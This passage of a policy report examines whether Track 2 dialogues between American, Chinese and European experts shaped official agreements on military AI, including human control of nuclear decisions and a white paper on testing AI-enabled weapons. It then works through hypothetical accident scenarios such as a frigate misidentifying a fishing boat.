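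If Hass is right, the Geneva meeting also raises doubts about the unofficial talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met at least nine times by then, and such a dialogue should, among other things, help officials learn what the other side will want to discuss. Either nobody warned the American delegation that the Chinese would bring up export controls, or it was warned and could do nothing about it. Agreeing an agenda is a job for diplomats, though, and academics cannot do it for them.

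Sullivan said the Geneva talks produced no significant results, though both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The presidents agreed on their statement six months later. Between the two, at a conference in Seoul, China refused to sign a text ruling out AI in nuclear launches. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan of this and asked how Beijing's position had changed (The White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Sullivan said he could not speak to Beijing's decision-making. He said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did.

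The refusal in Seoul is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of Track 2 talks had persuaded Beijing to accept the principle. The Chinese may have objected to something else in the Seoul text, or they may have been saving the concession for a meeting with the American president, where they could get more in return. Track 2 could have helped in the background in either case, but both explanations are plausible without it, and the content of the unofficial talks does not explain why Beijing refused in Seoul but agreed in Lima.

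### What the witnesses saw

A second claim of influence concerns the two leaders' 2023 summit. In the same week as the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for a Track 2 dialogue on military AI. One of the Americans, a former senior official who asked not to be named, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that without Track 2, AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven outcomes. The participant's reason was that the subject is so complicated that somebody first had to make officials on both sides comfortable with recommending it to their leaders.

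The participant also said that former officials pass on ideas from the talks when they "debrief over a beer" with colleagues who are still in government. The American team had met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before flying to Thailand, and planned to see them again afterwards. This is good evidence that the talks had a working channel to the US government. The participant could say only that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

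AI could have reached the 2023 agenda in other ways. Sullivan had announced his nuclear goal in June. Dong Ting, a Chinese researcher who joined the Brookings–Tsinghua terminology group that September, recalls that AI had by then become a buzzword in international security. The two presidents, who met in November 2023 and wanted something new to agree on, needed little prompting. The claim also rests on one anonymous person who has spent years in the talks and would naturally like them to have mattered. That is a good reason not to rely on the claim, though not to disbelieve it.

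The best testimony comes from Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. Beijing cut off direct military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran told KPBS that her side then used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how military communications might resume, at what level and on what topics. It took the results back to formal channels and negotiated there. Biden and Xi restored the military talks at Woodside.

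Beran knew what the government was trying to do and can connect the unofficial conversation to the negotiation that followed. She has a stake in the subject, since she is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. But her account is specific, and the influence it describes is modest. The government already knew what it wanted and used the unofficial meetings to find out how Beijing might react. Shanahan describes a different kind of influence, in which experts laid the groundwork over years. Beran's example also concerns military communications. The link to the nuclear statement comes from Shanahan, and Beran did not make it in that interview.

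People closer to the Lima negotiation have not attributed the statement to Track 2 talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) introduces its passage on AI by crediting the official dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, also treats the nuclear statement as a product of the official talks in Geneva. Sullivan calls Track 2 discussions valuable and wants them to continue, but he does not credit them with the statement and says nothing can substitute for direct talks between governments.

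This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments seldom credit academics in readouts. Sullivan also has an interest in not mentioning the unofficial talks, since a statement that took his team a year of hard bargaining reflects better on him than one that outsiders had partly prepared.

Chinese accounts would be more useful evidence than further American ones, but few are available. When the moderator of the 2025 webinar asked Xiao how the dialogue had measured up to Chinese hopes, she talked about understanding and trust among the experts, and conceded that tension between the two countries had limited progress. She did not mention Lima in that answer.

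### What would count as proof

Each government also had its own reasons to agree. Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he wanted to start with a simple principle. Agreeing was easy for Xi in one respect, because leaders who guard their authority closely are unlikely to want software deciding on nuclear war. But Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Sullivan points out that a bilateral deal would reveal a disagreement between Beijing and Moscow. "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", he writes, contrary to what Wang and others had expected in 2023.

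The principle is also so general that its appearance in both the experts' proposal and the governments' statement is little evidence of influence. Almost anyone writing a first rule for AI and nuclear weapons would say that a human should decide whether to use the weapons, so the two groups could easily have reached it independently. A match on an unusual detail would be stronger evidence, for example if the experts had proposed 48 hours' notice before any test of an AI early-warning system and the two governments had then adopted the same notice period.

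The documents that could settle the question are not public. The most useful would be a memo from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry, written before the negotiation began, along with evidence that an official changed position after reading it. Early American drafts would also help if they contained language from the unofficial talks. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says the teams exchanged memos before the initial rounds, including on the ways AI can fail, so historians may one day be able to compare those memos with the official records.

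Without documents, researchers could look for influence by checking which of the dialogues' proposals governments adopted and which they did not. Members have made many specific proposals, such as Kahl's and Sun Chenghao's. If governments took up only the one idea that was already in Sullivan's speech, the record would suggest that the experts and officials were drawing on the same public sources. If several specific proposals appeared in official texts a year or two later, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also ask Chinese officials who negotiated in 2024 where they first encountered the idea, although the officials might not remember or might not say.

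The public evidence does not support Shanahan's word "only". It is quite believable, though, that by 2024 some people with access to both governments had discussed AI and nuclear weapons with each other for years, had found the subject less contentious than they feared, and had said so at home. That would have made a negotiator's work somewhat easier. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether there would have been a statement without it. Rani found the same kind of uncertainty in the far better documented case of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

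Even if unofficial talks did bring about the statement, it was a limited achievement. The presidents' declaration was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The text published by the White House does not define human control or provide any way to check it. Dawn reported at the time that a Chinese government summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, so both sides are at least on record.

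### Official talks in 2026

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance Donald Trump's team would carry the agreement forward. He told the Los Angeles Times that he urged them during the transition to take up the AI dialogue, but that they favoured a hands-off approach and did not seem very interested. Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years.

The administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a model Anthropic released in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and it alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. By the time Trump flew to Beijing in May, the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, and during the visit he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

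Progress was slow. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that few details were public in July. Meanwhile, former American officials were arguing for holding talks at all. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument might persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also confirm a Chinese delegate's worst suspicions. Sullivan says that Beijing naturally treats American proposals for limits as a trap.

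In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reported that Trump's team still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Looking back at Geneva that month, Center saw some reasons why the result might be better this time: more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously, China had gained confidence from its own capable models, and its leaders talked about safety a little more openly.

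Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before Xi's visit, and the American side proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the Washington summit on 24 September, the presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a separate communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, in which the American side promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting also affirmed that AI must stay under human control, which resembles the Lima statement but omits the word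 "nuclear". The package has no means of verification, and War on the Rocks (2026) classes it as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

The incident channel shows that timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Tianjiao Jiang's paper calling for a hotline came out shortly before the summit, but it did not give the two governments the idea. American officials had been talking about an emergency channel for AI since at least May, and the Los Angeles Times traces Chinese interest in one back to Woodside. The paper could still have influenced how the governments design the channel, which they had yet to describe in any detail.

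Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent gave a fuller account in a television interview the next day, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes. Later in the interview he said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

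The difference is large. If the software on an unmanned patrol boat chose to fire a warning shot at a fishing vessel, the first version would require a human to take part in the decision, because it is a military one. The second version would not, because a warning shot is not a major operation. An accidental crisis is also more likely to begin with a single shot like this than with a major offensive that nobody ordered.

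No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, so outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents meant, or whether Xi would describe it in either way. The Lima meeting produced one vague sentence, but the two governments put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that people should work these out before suffering terrible consequences. Schneider's games for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are work of this kind.

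### Unofficial talks under a less interested government

Some Track 2 participants say that the Trump administration engages with their dialogues less than earlier administrations did, and that this has made the work harder, according to KPBS. This is to be expected, because the channel that the anonymous participant described relies on former officials and their friends in office. Little gets through when those friends have left or have not been told to take an interest.

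The meetings have continued. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found them very substantive. She noticed a shared sense of vulnerability that she did not find in the official disputes over chips and stolen intellectual property. Shanahan noticed that his Chinese counterparts now admit they are behind in some areas and say AI is too important not to discuss.

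Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on economics that includes AI. He values such talks as a "road map" of how each side might act and react in different situations, but says they need some support from both governments to work. In September 2026, he saw a vacuum of leadership. "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum", he said, though they can gain time and prepare for new official talks.

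Kennedy's view fits the events of 2023 and 2024 better than Shanahan's does. In Beran's example, the unofficial talks were useful because someone in the White House wanted to restore military communications and was ready to negotiate after hearing the results. Her plans for the National Committee's next meeting follow the same pattern. She intended to wait for whatever Trump and Xi said about AI in Washington and use it to start the experts' discussion.

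## The international white paper on testing military AI

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper that sets out 22 practices for testing weapons and other military systems with significant AI components. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they had discussed and revised it for nearly two years in a Track 2 setting to find out whether experts from several delegations could agree on such practices. When Kahl proposed almost a year later that Washington and Beijing exchange testing processes, the white paper already provided a list of practices to start from.

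### Two conveners and an older draft

INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, published the full paper, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which co-hosts the dialogue, published a summary. Eric Richardson, INHR's founding president, was a diplomat and lawyer at the State Department until 2018, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *Eric Richardson*. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), the announcement of a later event, also dates the dialogue to 2018.

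The conveners call the dialogue trilateral because it has an American, a Chinese and an international delegation. Its members come from 13 countries, including India, Russia, South Korea and Poland, according to *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, a later INHR/CNAS paper from the same talks. CNAS mentions Russians at the earlier meetings but not among the experts who completed the testing paper.

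Business people took part, though nobody has reported any in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. CNAS lists corporate backgrounds alongside military, diplomatic, intelligence, computer science and legal ones, and INHR and CNAS also mention "private sector professionals", but neither organization names a company. The description could fit a retired arms executive or an engineer who tests language models, whose expertise would be very different.

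Much of the money came from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give to good causes. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024) also lists a grant to CNAS for Track 2 dialogues with China and Russia on military AI. CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents as an institution. The white paper therefore has only the authority of its drafters, and no government backs it.

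The project very probably grew out of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*, a draft that Chinese, American and other experts worked on for two years. The code's statement of purpose closely resembles the white paper's. Shanahan recalls that the Americans and Chinese were writing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct when he joined the talks.

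The earlier group looked for "principles and limitations" on AI-enabled weapons, while the later one looked for principles and practices for testing them. The later document also dropped weapons design from its list of backgrounds and added computer science and corporate experience. Most militaries want good testing anyway, so rivals can agree on it more easily than on limits.

### The meeting in Thailand

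The American participants intended to finalise the testing standards in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop, which reported on the meeting, did not name its conveners, but it almost certainly belonged to this series. INHR and CNAS write that their dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand that month, and the anonymous former official who spoke to DefenseScoop said the group's next theme was chemical and biological weapons. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* identifies that official as a participant in talks that Founders Pledge had helped to fund. Its list of grants includes €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks, organised by INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

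The former official also explained how the group came to discuss testing. According to the official, the Chinese side preferred to start with broad principles, and the Americans responded with scenarios. In one role-play, a weapon belonging to an imaginary country, say Green-Land, hits an aircraft belonging to another, Blue-Land, and kills the pilot. Green-Land then has to convince Blue-Land that the algorithm was at fault and that nobody ordered the attack.

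Blue-Land has no reason to believe this. The explanation is credible only if the country giving it has already done a great deal of work on safety standards and been open about it. The former official, an American, called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", though the Chinese might describe it differently.

When the talks turned to acceptable error rates, someone the American calls a Chinese official suggested a 75 percent safety level. The Americans asked whether he really found a 25 percent risk of an accident acceptable, and he asked whether the cost was one dead American. He may have been joking. None of the 22 practices contains a number, so the experts evidently agreed on how to test but not on how good a result has to be.

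An official would also be an odd participant in a Track 2 dialogue. The American may have used "official" loosely, to mean a retired official or a scholar at a state institution.

The group did not finish in Thailand, or at least did not publish anything until seven months later.

### Testing from design to retirement

A fuller version of the list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), sorts the practices into three groups. Ten concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building.

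Much of the first group follows from one difference between AI and older equipment. A military can test an artillery shell, approve the design and expect the ten-thousandth shell to behave like the first. An AI model may change whenever its developers retrain it, and it may behave differently in a new place even without changes. The experts therefore want testers involved from the first design decisions, further tests before every move to a different operational environment, and testing that continues until the system is retired.

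The white paper also recommends that tests resemble real operations as closely as possible, and an example shows how much this matters. Suppose an air-defence classifier sees 1,000 radar tracks, 10 of them hostile. It detects 95 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990. On average, it will raise 9 or 10 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so an operator who trusts an alert will be wrong about two times in three.

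Suppose the developers had instead tested the same classifier on 500 hostile tracks and 500 harmless ones, perhaps because a balanced set was easier to put together. It would have raised 475 correct alerts and only 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its alerts would have been right. The classifier has the same error rates in the field, but hostile aircraft are much rarer there, so a smaller share of its alerts are right. A commander who had seen only the test report would trust the alerts far too much.

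The experts acknowledge that realistic data are hard to get. Militaries have few chances to record an enemy's aircraft on a real attack, and the enemy tries hard to prevent it. Militaries may have to add synthetic data, and they should keep track of where all their data came from and who has handled them. Test plans should also state how far the testers will rely on simulation and how they will check the simulator. If the simulator's designers assume that attackers fly low and fast, a classifier can score very well in simulation and still miss an attacker who flies high and slow.

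Attackers will try to fool the system, for example by jamming the radar, imitating an airliner's flight path or corrupting the classifier's training data. The experts recommend testing models and datasets specifically for such attacks. They also recommend red teams, groups that attack the logic of the design to find errors its makers did not anticipate. A high-risk autonomous weapon also needs a safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong.

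### Operators, language models and lawyers

Testing the classifier alone would not show how its operators respond to 29 alerts, most of them false. They may dismiss the real one after a quiet month or believe a false one during a crisis. The experts want tests to establish whether and to what extent people can supervise the system under operational conditions, so that commanders and operators remain responsible for targeting decisions.

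The fuller text uses a stronger phrase, "complete control" over the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. No test could establish complete control, but a commander can learn something useful about a system's limits from testing. For example, a test might show that operators rejected 18 of 20 false alerts when they had a minute for each, but only 11 when they had ten seconds.

A separate practice deals with large language models, which militaries may use to summarise intelligence or suggest courses of action. The experts ask testers to pay attention to how developers have adapted the model, including by training it on people's ratings of its answers and connecting it to a store of documents. Errors in critical decision-support and weapon control systems must stay within "negligible limits", which the developers must specify and test. This is the strictest requirement on the list and probably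 the hardest to meet, because a language model can keep making new kinds of mistake, while the air-defence classifier can make only two, misses and false alarms, which testers can count.

Tests should also produce the evidence lawyers need for legal reviews, in which states determine whether their forces can use a new weapon in compliance with international humanitarian law. A lawyer reviewing the classifier will want to know how often it mistakes airliners for bombers. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that legal thinking about military AI must be based on verifiable testing.

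### After the system enters service

The deployment practices extend these checks to the system as a whole. A good classifier may fail once technicians connect it to an old radar and a new missile battery, so the experts want testers to examine the combination as well as the parts. A military should also identify and deal with the hazards of a new setting before moving a system there, because a classifier that worked over an empty desert may perform badly beside a busy airport.

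Some systems continue to learn while in use. The experts say this can keep improving performance, but warn that such a system may enter states that nobody has tested and becomes more exposed to cyberattack. They want special care with lethal weapons that learn this way, but do not recommend a ban.

The wording becomes weaker as the list moves from engineers to governments. AI testing "must" include realistic data, but governments only "should consider" what role the United Nations might play, whether to set standards for investigating serious incidents, and which practices might one day form part of a binding agreement. The experts were apparently confident about what a good test looks like but much less sure what states would accept from one another. Their final recommendation is that states follow the precautionary principle, which here means caution, pause and review until they have more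 experience with these systems.

### American practice, and the little that is public about China's

The practices are recommendations and do not describe what any particular military does. An outsider who wants to know what a military does has to compare the recommendations with what that military publishes, which is possible for the United States.

American guidance also supports testing throughout a system's life. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), issued two months after the white paper, calls for testers to join early in development and for continuous evaluation as a model changes. It explains that AI systems change so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from any one test. The department also acknowledges on its testing office's website that comprehensive testing is unrealistic, and wants to gather evidence at the most informative points in development.

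The Pentagon is further from the experts' recommendations on data and human operators. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that "data problems abound", including problems with realism and availability, and that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. The gap is probably wider still for language models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the Pentagon lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Without such benchmarks, a military can hardly show that a language model's errors are negligible.

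Both guidebooks came out after the white paper, but that is poor evidence that it influenced them. Former Pentagon officials took part in the dialogue and may well have brought American ideas about testing to it, so the resemblance could just as easily mean that the white paper reflects Pentagon thinking.

Much less is known about Chinese practice. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* reports that, despite requests for dialogue, the United States knows very little about how robust the Chinese military's testing is. Beijing's 2022 paper on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as Tsinghua's glossary quotes it, does not explain how anyone tests them.

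When Chinese experts agree that a military should retest a system before moving it to a new region, their agreement shows that informed people in China find the standard reasonable. An American reader still cannot tell whether the People's Liberation Army already does this, plans to, or has never considered it. But American officials can now ask specifically whether it retests systems before redeploying them, and who decides whether a system has passed.

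### What a country could tell its rivals

The experts want states to publish parts of their testing processes, as far as national security allows. They suggest releasing design policy and documentation standards, the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how serious an accident is, and the procedures for legal review. For the air-defence classifier, this would divide the facts about its test roughly as follows.

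| Fact about the test | Share or withhold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tests included jamming and heavy civilian air traffic | Share, in general terms | A rival learns that the testers looked for confusion; details of the jamming would help an attacker |
| Who approves the system, and who can refuse | Share | This gives away nothing about performance |
| A software update, a new radar or a new region triggers a retest | Share | After an accident, a rival can ask whether the retest took place |
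| The 95 percent detection rate and the 2 percent false-alarm rate | Withhold | An attacker could work out how many aircraft are likely to get through |
| The score at which the classifier treats a track as hostile | Withhold | An attacker could try to stay just below it |
| The radar recordings used in training and testing | Withhold | They reveal which foreign aircraft the country has observed, and which it has not |

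The threshold score is particularly sensitive because a rival who knew it would know whether the defenders worry more about shooting down an airliner or missing a bomber. Suppose the military raises the threshold, so that false alarms fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent while detection falls to 80 percent. Operators now see about ten alerts per 1,000 tracks, and eight of them are correct, but two in ten hostile aircraft go undetected.

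The facts in the top half of the table are still of some use in a crisis. If the classifier's alert leads a battery to fire on a patrol aircraft, the other country can ask whether a recent update triggered a retest, who approved the result and whether the tests covered patrol aircraft. A government that had published its rules would find it awkward to have no answers, though it could still lie.

Some information will leak whatever the rules are. The former official assumes that every meeting includes someone whose job is to collect intelligence on the Americans, and does not mind: "We actually want to impart information." That is sensible for information about process, but sharing information about thresholds would be reckless.

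### Who investigates an accident

The experts also ask governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. States would have to decide which incidents call for an investigation, whether it may extend beyond the country concerned, who sees classified information about the system, and how much to disclose about the findings and the repair.

The former official thought this could be among the most practical parts of the guidelines, but saw obstacles. China would not admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, after a military accident, and the United States would not admit a Chinese team either. Each country would therefore need a way to trust its rival to find the cause by itself and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

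Published procedures would help a little. If a country had promised to withdraw any system involved in a fatal accident, its rival could watch for signs that it had done so, such as the battery's radar no longer transmitting. In discussing rules for autonomous vehicles, Horowitz and Scharre similarly point out that other countries can observe how a machine behaves even when they cannot inspect its code. But outsiders could not confirm the repair, because a silent radar may mean that engineers are retraining the classifier, or only that they have switched the radar off for a week.

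### Does better testing arm the adversary?

One objection is that if the United States helps China test its weapons properly, those weapons will work better, and may one day do so against Americans.

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged an objection to their own proposals, that if openness about testing succeeds, potential adversaries will learn how to test well and may field more effective systems. Their first reply is that a country can share how its bureaucracy handles testing while keeping the technical methods to itself. The United States already does this with legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without releasing its own reviews of specific weapons.

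Their second reply is that an adversary's unreliable weapons are dangerous too. A government has to decide whether a rival's effective system is a greater threat than one that might attack by mistake, and Horowitz and Scharre do not say which is worse.

The air-defence example suggests that a country cannot help its rival with safety alone. Suppose better testing helps the rival's engineers halve the false-alarm rate to 1 percent without missing any more hostile aircraft. About 10 harmless tracks in the 1,000 now trigger an alert, down from 20, and airliners near the border are safer. But the rival could instead lower the threshold until false alarms return to 2 percent, and so catch more attacking aircraft. Its neighbours have no say in which it chooses. Founders Pledge sees the same problem in civilian AI, where a training method that makes models safer also makes them more useful.

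The case for sharing test practices is strongest for systems that routinely meet foreign forces in peacetime, and weak for those that would be used only in a major war. Two air forces that meet every week over disputed waters and do not want a war have more to fear from a false alarm than from a well-tuned missile battery. Once they are at war, each would be glad if the other's classifier failed. Horowitz and Scharre note a similar shift in how a military treats its own testing, because extra checks do it little harm in peacetime but delay can do serious harm in wartime.

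The objection is not very convincing against the white paper itself. The paper's practices are general, and any competent test engineer would recognise most of them. The Pentagon already publishes guidebooks for working testers, which anyone in Beijing can download. The objection is stronger against possible next steps, such as an exchange of the error logs that Sun Chenghao proposed, because these would show where a system fails.

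### Little sign of official uptake

No government appears to have adopted the white paper. Participants in the dialogue have continued to promote their work, and on 4 September 2025 INHR held a side event in Geneva during the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The speakers had all taken part in the dialogue and included a retired associate professor from China's National Defence University, a retired Indian lieutenant general and a scholar from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Delegates could hear from people who had discussed these questions with counterparts from rival countries for years. Ideas from the dialogue could plausibly enter policy this way, though nobody has shown that any have.

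Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Geneva as the first gathering of states on military AI under United Nations auspices. The states considered voluntary measures, including exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), published the same month, Human Rights Watch asks states to establish a process for developing common good practices on testing, legal review and auditing. Experts had written down many such practices 18 months earlier, but Human Rights Watch wants states to do this themselves, and a paper by academics and retired officials cannot replace that.

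The dialogue's focus has meanwhile moved to biology. INHR had briefed policymakers on AI and biological risks at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. On 12 December 2025 it presented recommendations on the subject at the United Nations in Geneva, as announced in INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025). Fifteen named organisations from several countries endorsed the recommendations, including research centres in Tianjin and at Johns Hopkins.

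Funders have encouraged the move. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* records a $200,000 grant to INHR for talks on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI, including the risks from AI agents. The work still includes testing, since the biology recommendations include safety evaluations of AI models before release. But here companies own most of the dangerous models, and the experts fear misuse by terrorists as much as by states.

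The part of the white paper on accidents would be well suited to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. The two governments have not yet said who would investigate an incident, or what they would have to show before the system involved went back into service.

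## The China-Europe dialogue and its accident scenarios

In a Track 2 dialogue that met four times in 2024 and 2025, Chinese and European experts worked through two hypothetical accidents, one at sea and one on land, of the kind an incident channel would have to handle. Tsinghua's CISS, which also runs the talks with Brookings, convened the dialogue with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva foundation that mediates in armed conflicts.

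The idea for the dialogue came from HD. At a meeting with CISS in October 2023, HD staff members Adam Cooper and Netta Goussac argued for a dialogue on the risks and governance of military AI, according to CISS (2023). HD had worked in China since 2008 and had already tried something more ambitious with Chinese and American experts.

That earlier project was the draft code of conduct, released around 2021, before the white paper on testing. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* explains that the experts wanted to set aside public positions. They hoped to find common limits before AI-enabled systems became too widespread to restrict. Some of the experts had attended the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Europeans and Latin Americans formed a third delegation.

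The participants reached only a weak agreement. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's release notice, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports a consensus that "considering restrictions" like those in the code could make the systems safer and escalation less likely. A participant could accept that and still reject every restriction in the draft. No state appears to have adopted the code.

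The China-Europe dialogue had easier aims: to understand how military AI could cause unintended escalation, to identify confidence-building measures, and to look for ways to cooperate on governance.

### Who took part

The second round was held online on 13 May 2024. The third was held in Seoul on 8 September, shortly before the conference there where China refused to sign the text on nuclear launches. The fourth was held in Munich on 12 February 2025, a day before the US–China dialogue opened in the same city. Some of the Chinese experts, such as Sun Chenghao and Lu Chuanying, belong to both groups and can carry ideas between them.

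CISS (2024) lists participants in the online round from universities and institutes including Leiden, Amsterdam, Peking University and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It also lists participants from the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which is part of the Swedish government. A researcher at either of these two institutions has an official tie, even when speaking only as an individual. CISS (2024) also names two participants in the Seoul round from the National Defence University, but both had already left the university.

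CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) says that technology companies took part, but no source names one. CISS's notices on the second, third and fourth rounds do not mention any companies. Company staff may have attended the first round, or they may have been among the many participants whom CISS did not name. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the companies built weapons, sensors for ships or chatbots, or whether their staff contributed anything that academics could not have.

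Engineers were not prominent in Munich. CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists six keynote speakers, all from universities, including three professors of law. Lawyers are the right people to ask about responsibility for an accident, but they are less likely than engineers to know why a classifier confuses two kinds of boat.

### From a list of risks to cases

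The group began by sorting the risks. The summary lists technical weaknesses, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, and human weaknesses, above all automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. It also lists malfunctions and misreadings in the field, faked videos that inflame a crisis, and the possibility that AI makes states quicker to use force.

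Almost anyone could agree to such a list. Even so, the two language versions differ on how much the experts agreed. In the English summary, participants "identified a common set of risks". The Chinese version, CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), says they discussed the risks but does not mention a common set. The difference may just be due to loose translation.

In the second round the experts split into a land group and a sea group, wrote peacetime scenarios, and looked for points where AI could make matters worse. In Seoul they reviewed the scenarios again and separated technical, human and strategic causes. They concluded that reducing the risk would take safer technology, better training, better decision-making procedures and more transparency.

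Writing a case is harder than listing causes because the causes have to occur in some order, and someone has to be able to stop them. A case also shows what each government would need to know about the other.

### The ship that was not a threat

CISS has published only the outline of the maritime scenario, in which a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. The experts worried about gaps and biases in the training data, automated decisions, and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other afterwards.

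This hypothetical version of the case includes some invented details. A European frigate in the South China Sea detects a small boat ten nautical miles away, closing at 20 knots. The boat will arrive in half an hour and sends no transponder signal. The frigate's software was trained mostly on merchant ships that do send one, so it labels the boat a probable attack craft. It is actually a Chinese fishing boat whose skipper has switched off the transponder to keep a good fishing ground secret.

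At this point the Chinese have the most useful knowledge, which is about how fishing crews behave. If the frigate's navy knew how often fishing crews in these waters go silent, and why they sometimes head straight for a warship (to keep it off their nets, for example), it could retrain the software or at least warn the frigate's crew. China could share this information without revealing anything about its weapons. It might still refuse, because some Chinese fishing boats also serve in a maritime militia, and Beijing may not want foreign navies to become good at identifying them.

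The Chinese would want to know whether the frigate's navy had ever tested its software on small boats without transponders, but they would not need the error rate.

Next the label appears on a screen, and an officer has to decide how to respond. Suppose the watch team used to need 12 minutes to classify a boat, which left 18 minutes to radio it, send a helicopter or turn away. The software needs one minute, which leaves 29. If the crew spends the extra 11 minutes checking, the software has made the encounter safer, but if the navy's procedures let the crew respond as soon as the label appears, the frigate may fire a warning shot before anyone has looked at the boat through binoculars.

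The summary recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. The example suggests that the software can stay as fast as it is if the procedure gives people the time it saves. The other country would therefore most want to know whether someone must confirm the identification by a second means before the ship uses force. A navy would lose little by publishing its rule on this, although an attacker who knew of a required check could try to exploit the delay.

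Then the frigate fires its warning shot. The skipper calls home, and Chinese officials learn that a foreign warship has fired at fishermen. The officials do not know that software was involved, and the frigate's captain does not yet know that the boat was harmless, so both sides would benefit from quickly sharing what they know.

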